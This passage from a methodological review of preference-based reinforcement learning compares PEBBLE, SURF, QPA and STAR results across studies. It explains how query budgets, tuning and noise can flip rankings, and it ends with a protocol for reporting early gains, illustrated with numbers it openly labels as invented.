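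Even when two studies use the same number of queries, the teacher may see more behaviour per query in one than in the other. Park and colleagues list 50-step segments for PEBBLE and 60-step segments for SURF, which then cuts them to between 45 and 55 steps. If the teacher judged the full 60-step segments, each SURF query covered a fifth more behaviour than a PEBBLE query.

The number of updates per environment step can determine whether a method appears to work. Korniak and colleagues varied this number from 2 down to 1/16 on thirteen humanoid tasks, comparing uniform replay with replay that favours recent experience. The two performed about the same with many updates, but favouring recent experience gave a clear advantage with few. Two research groups could therefore test the same replay rule and disagree about whether it helps. This matters especially for QPA, because half of its critic's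 training data comes from recent trajectories.

However, identical settings aren't always fair. Bai and colleagues gave every method the same network architecture and shared settings, such as learning rate and batch size. This ensures that no method wins because it has a larger network, but it may handicap a method that works best with different settings. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues instead tuned every algorithm separately for each environment. They gave PEBBLE, Preference PPO and the reference agents the same kind of exploration phase, but it lasted 10,000 steps for PEBBLE and 32,000 for Preference PPO. A reasonable compromise is to match the resources the user must supply, mainly queries, environment steps and computing, and to give each method the same amount of tuning to find its own best settings.

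Tuning uses supervision that the query budget doesn't count. Researchers usually choose settings by comparing true returns, which aren't available for a real task without a reward function. Every trial also uses labels. For Preference PPO on the arm tasks, Lee and colleagues chose the interval between feedback sessions from four values and the size of a session from five. Trying all twenty combinations once with 10,000 queries each would take 200,000 labels, or 167 to 278 hours of a person's time at three to five seconds per query. A scripted teacher provides these labels without using anyone's time, and the reported budget would still be 10,000 queries.

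Picking the best trial also inflates the score. If twenty settings are equally good and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of twenty runs will score about 0.37 above the true average. Researchers can avoid this by rerunning the chosen setting from new random starting points and reporting only the new runs.

Researchers often tune a new method more than the old one they compare it with. Hu and colleagues varied the size of QPA's recent buffer by task but kept SURF's published settings, including on tasks for which Park and colleagues had never tuned it. This isn't dishonest, but it gives the new method an advantage.

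### SURF against PEBBLE

Park and colleagues found that SURF beat PEBBLE on all nine of their tasks. Bai and colleagues found that SURF averaged 0.430 of the reference agent's performance and PEBBLE 0.531, so the pseudo-labels and cropped clips that SURF adds to PEBBLE appear to hurt performance. Hu and colleagues also report results for both methods in their experiments with QPA.

| | SURF experiments | QPA experiments | STAR experiments |
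|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 3 locomotion, 6 arm | 6 locomotion, 3 arm | 3 locomotion, 3 arm |
| Runs per task | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Queries, locomotion | 50 to 1,000 | 60 to 10,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Queries, arm | 400 to 10,000 | 2,000 or 3,000 | 100 or 4,000 |
| Steps between sessions, walker and cheetah | 20,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| SURF code | Original | Official release | Public release |
| SURF against PEBBLE | Ahead on every task | Mixed | Behind on average |

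Query budgets differ most on the robot arm tasks. Park and colleagues used 400 queries to teach the arm to open a window, and SURF reached about 100% success while PEBBLE reached about 50%. Bai and colleagues allowed 100 queries for the same task. With so few labels, SURF may have trained on many of its own mistakes. But the small number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because SURF's advantage on the walker was largest with 50 and 100 labels.

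The arm tasks also account for only about a quarter of PEBBLE's lead over SURF in the STAR experiments, which was 0.049 on the arm tasks and 0.154 on the locomotion tasks. Hu and colleagues tested the same query budgets on the cheetah and the quadruped, and a similar one on the walker (150 queries instead of 200). On average across these three tasks, SURF's final return was 0.65 of the reference agent's and PEBBLE's was 0.59. The order was reversed even though both groups used the same tasks and number of runs, and both used released code for SURF.

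Less visible settings may explain part of this. Bai and colleagues list a feedback session every 5,000 steps. If each session had ten queries, as in the QPA experiments on the cheetah, 100 labels would run out after about 50,000 steps instead of 200,000. The reward model would have been trained on little competent running by then, and SURF would be extending that model's predictions to all later behavior.

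The details of SURF are also easy to get wrong. In the main text, Park and colleagues say they draw ten unlabelled pairs for every labelled one unless otherwise noted, but their appendix gives 100 for budgets below 1,000 queries. Someone who followed only the main text would use a tenth of the intended unlabelled data at the budgets where SURF is supposed to help most. Bai and colleagues list 50-step segments for PEBBLE and STAR, and if they used the same segments for SURF, its usual crops of up to 55 steps wouldn't fit. Nobody has tested whether any of these differences matters.

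Chance could explain much of the rest. In the QPA experiments, PEBBLE finished 59 points ahead of SURF on the cheetah with 100 queries and 33 ahead on the walking quadruped. If we treat the published standard deviations as variation between runs, the standard errors of these differences are about 104 and 154, so both leads are well below one standard error. On the three arm tasks, PEBBLE's average lead of 21 percentage points is about one and a half standard errors. SURF's lead on the walker is better established. It ranged from 222 to 339 points across the three budgets tested and was at least twice its standard error each time.

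The averages from the STAR experiments have no intervals. The learning curves have shaded areas, which the caption describes as 78% confidence intervals over five runs, but according to the text, Bai and colleagues report standard deviations. The 78% might be a slip for 68%, which is roughly the coverage of one standard error. If 78% is correct, a conventional 95% interval from five runs would be about 1.9 times as wide, so bands that look clearly separate could overlap at 95%.

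The evidence supports the claim that SURF helps the walker when labels are scarce, but not a general ranking of the two methods. STAR's lead over SURF has been shown only under the conditions of one study.

### Choosing a budget can choose the winner

Hu and colleagues tested the running cheetah with several budgets. The last column of the table gives the standard error of the lead, estimated from their published standard deviations.

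| Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | Lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 301 | 379 | SURF by 78 | 131 |
| 100 | 521 | 462 | PEBBLE by 59 | 104 |
| 140 | 499 | 591 | SURF by 92 | 95 |

PEBBLE ranks first in the middle row and SURF in the other two, so the apparent winner would depend on which row a paper reported. None of the leads exceeds one standard error, and PEBBLE's return is lower with 140 queries than with 100, which also suggests that these numbers are noisy.

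The comparison across tasks also depends on the budget. Hu and colleagues tried at least two budgets on each of four tasks, the walking walker, the running cheetah, the running quadruped and the standing humanoid. SURF beats PEBBLE on all four at the smallest budgets, but on only two at the budgets used in their main comparison. The small-budget win on the humanoid also means little, because neither agent had learned much about standing up. With 5,000 queries, the humanoid earned 45 with SURF and 28 with PEBBLE, a 59% improvement, but the reference agent earned 503.

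The stopping step matters just as much for claims about early learning. On the walking quadruped, QPA led the reference agent early in training, so a study that stopped then would give QPA a normalised return above 1. By the end of the run, QPA's normalised return was 0.72. Both figures would be accurate, but only the learning curve shows that the lead was temporary.

### A protocol for reporting early gains

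The following steps would make most of these problems visible to a reader.

1. Choose the tasks, query budgets and checkpoints before training. Include one checkpoint while the teacher is still answering queries and another well after the last query, because an agent may stall once the labels stop. Choosing in advance prevents researchers from searching a hundred checkpoints for a lead.

2. Test at least three budgets per task, spaced widely enough to matter, such as 100, 300 and 1,000 queries. A single budget can reverse the ranking, as it did on the cheetah.

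3. Publish the conditions for every method, including the reference agent: query times, clip lengths, pre-training steps, prior data, network sizes and updates per environment step. Start each curve at the agent's first step, so that pre-training counts.

4. Give each method the same number of tuning trials, preferably on tasks outside the comparison, and report the labels and true-return measurements that tuning used. Then freeze the settings and start new runs, because the best tuning run is partly lucky.

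5. Run each method at least ten times per task and budget, and keep the failures. With fewer runs, the intervals are wide and may themselves be unreliable.

6. Show the raw returns for each task before any average. Then normalise with fixed values, setting the random agent's return to 0 and the reference agent's final return to 1. An early return from a reference agent that has barely started learning makes a poor denominator.

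7. At each chosen checkpoint, report the difference between the methods' interquartile means with a 95% stratified bootstrap interval. Two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. Add the ordinary mean and the number of failed runs, which the interquartile mean can hide, and a performance profile to show how widely the runs share the gain.

8. Release the score of every run at every checkpoint. Other researchers can then apply a different normalisation or stopping step without repeating the training.

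Comparing two methods on six tasks at three budgets, with ten runs of each combination, takes 360 training runs, plus 60 for the reference agents. A group that can't do that many could drop some tasks or budgets and limit its claim to the rest, which would be better than doing only three runs of every combination.

A paper might then report the following results, which use invented numbers. With 100 queries per task, the new method's interquartile mean after 200,000 steps was 0.42 and PEBBLE's was 0.27, a difference of 0.15 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.25. After a million steps the difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.10. Four of the new method's 60 runs failed, compared with nine of PEBBLE's. These results would support the claim that the new method learns faster early on those six tasks with that budget, but not that its final performance is better.
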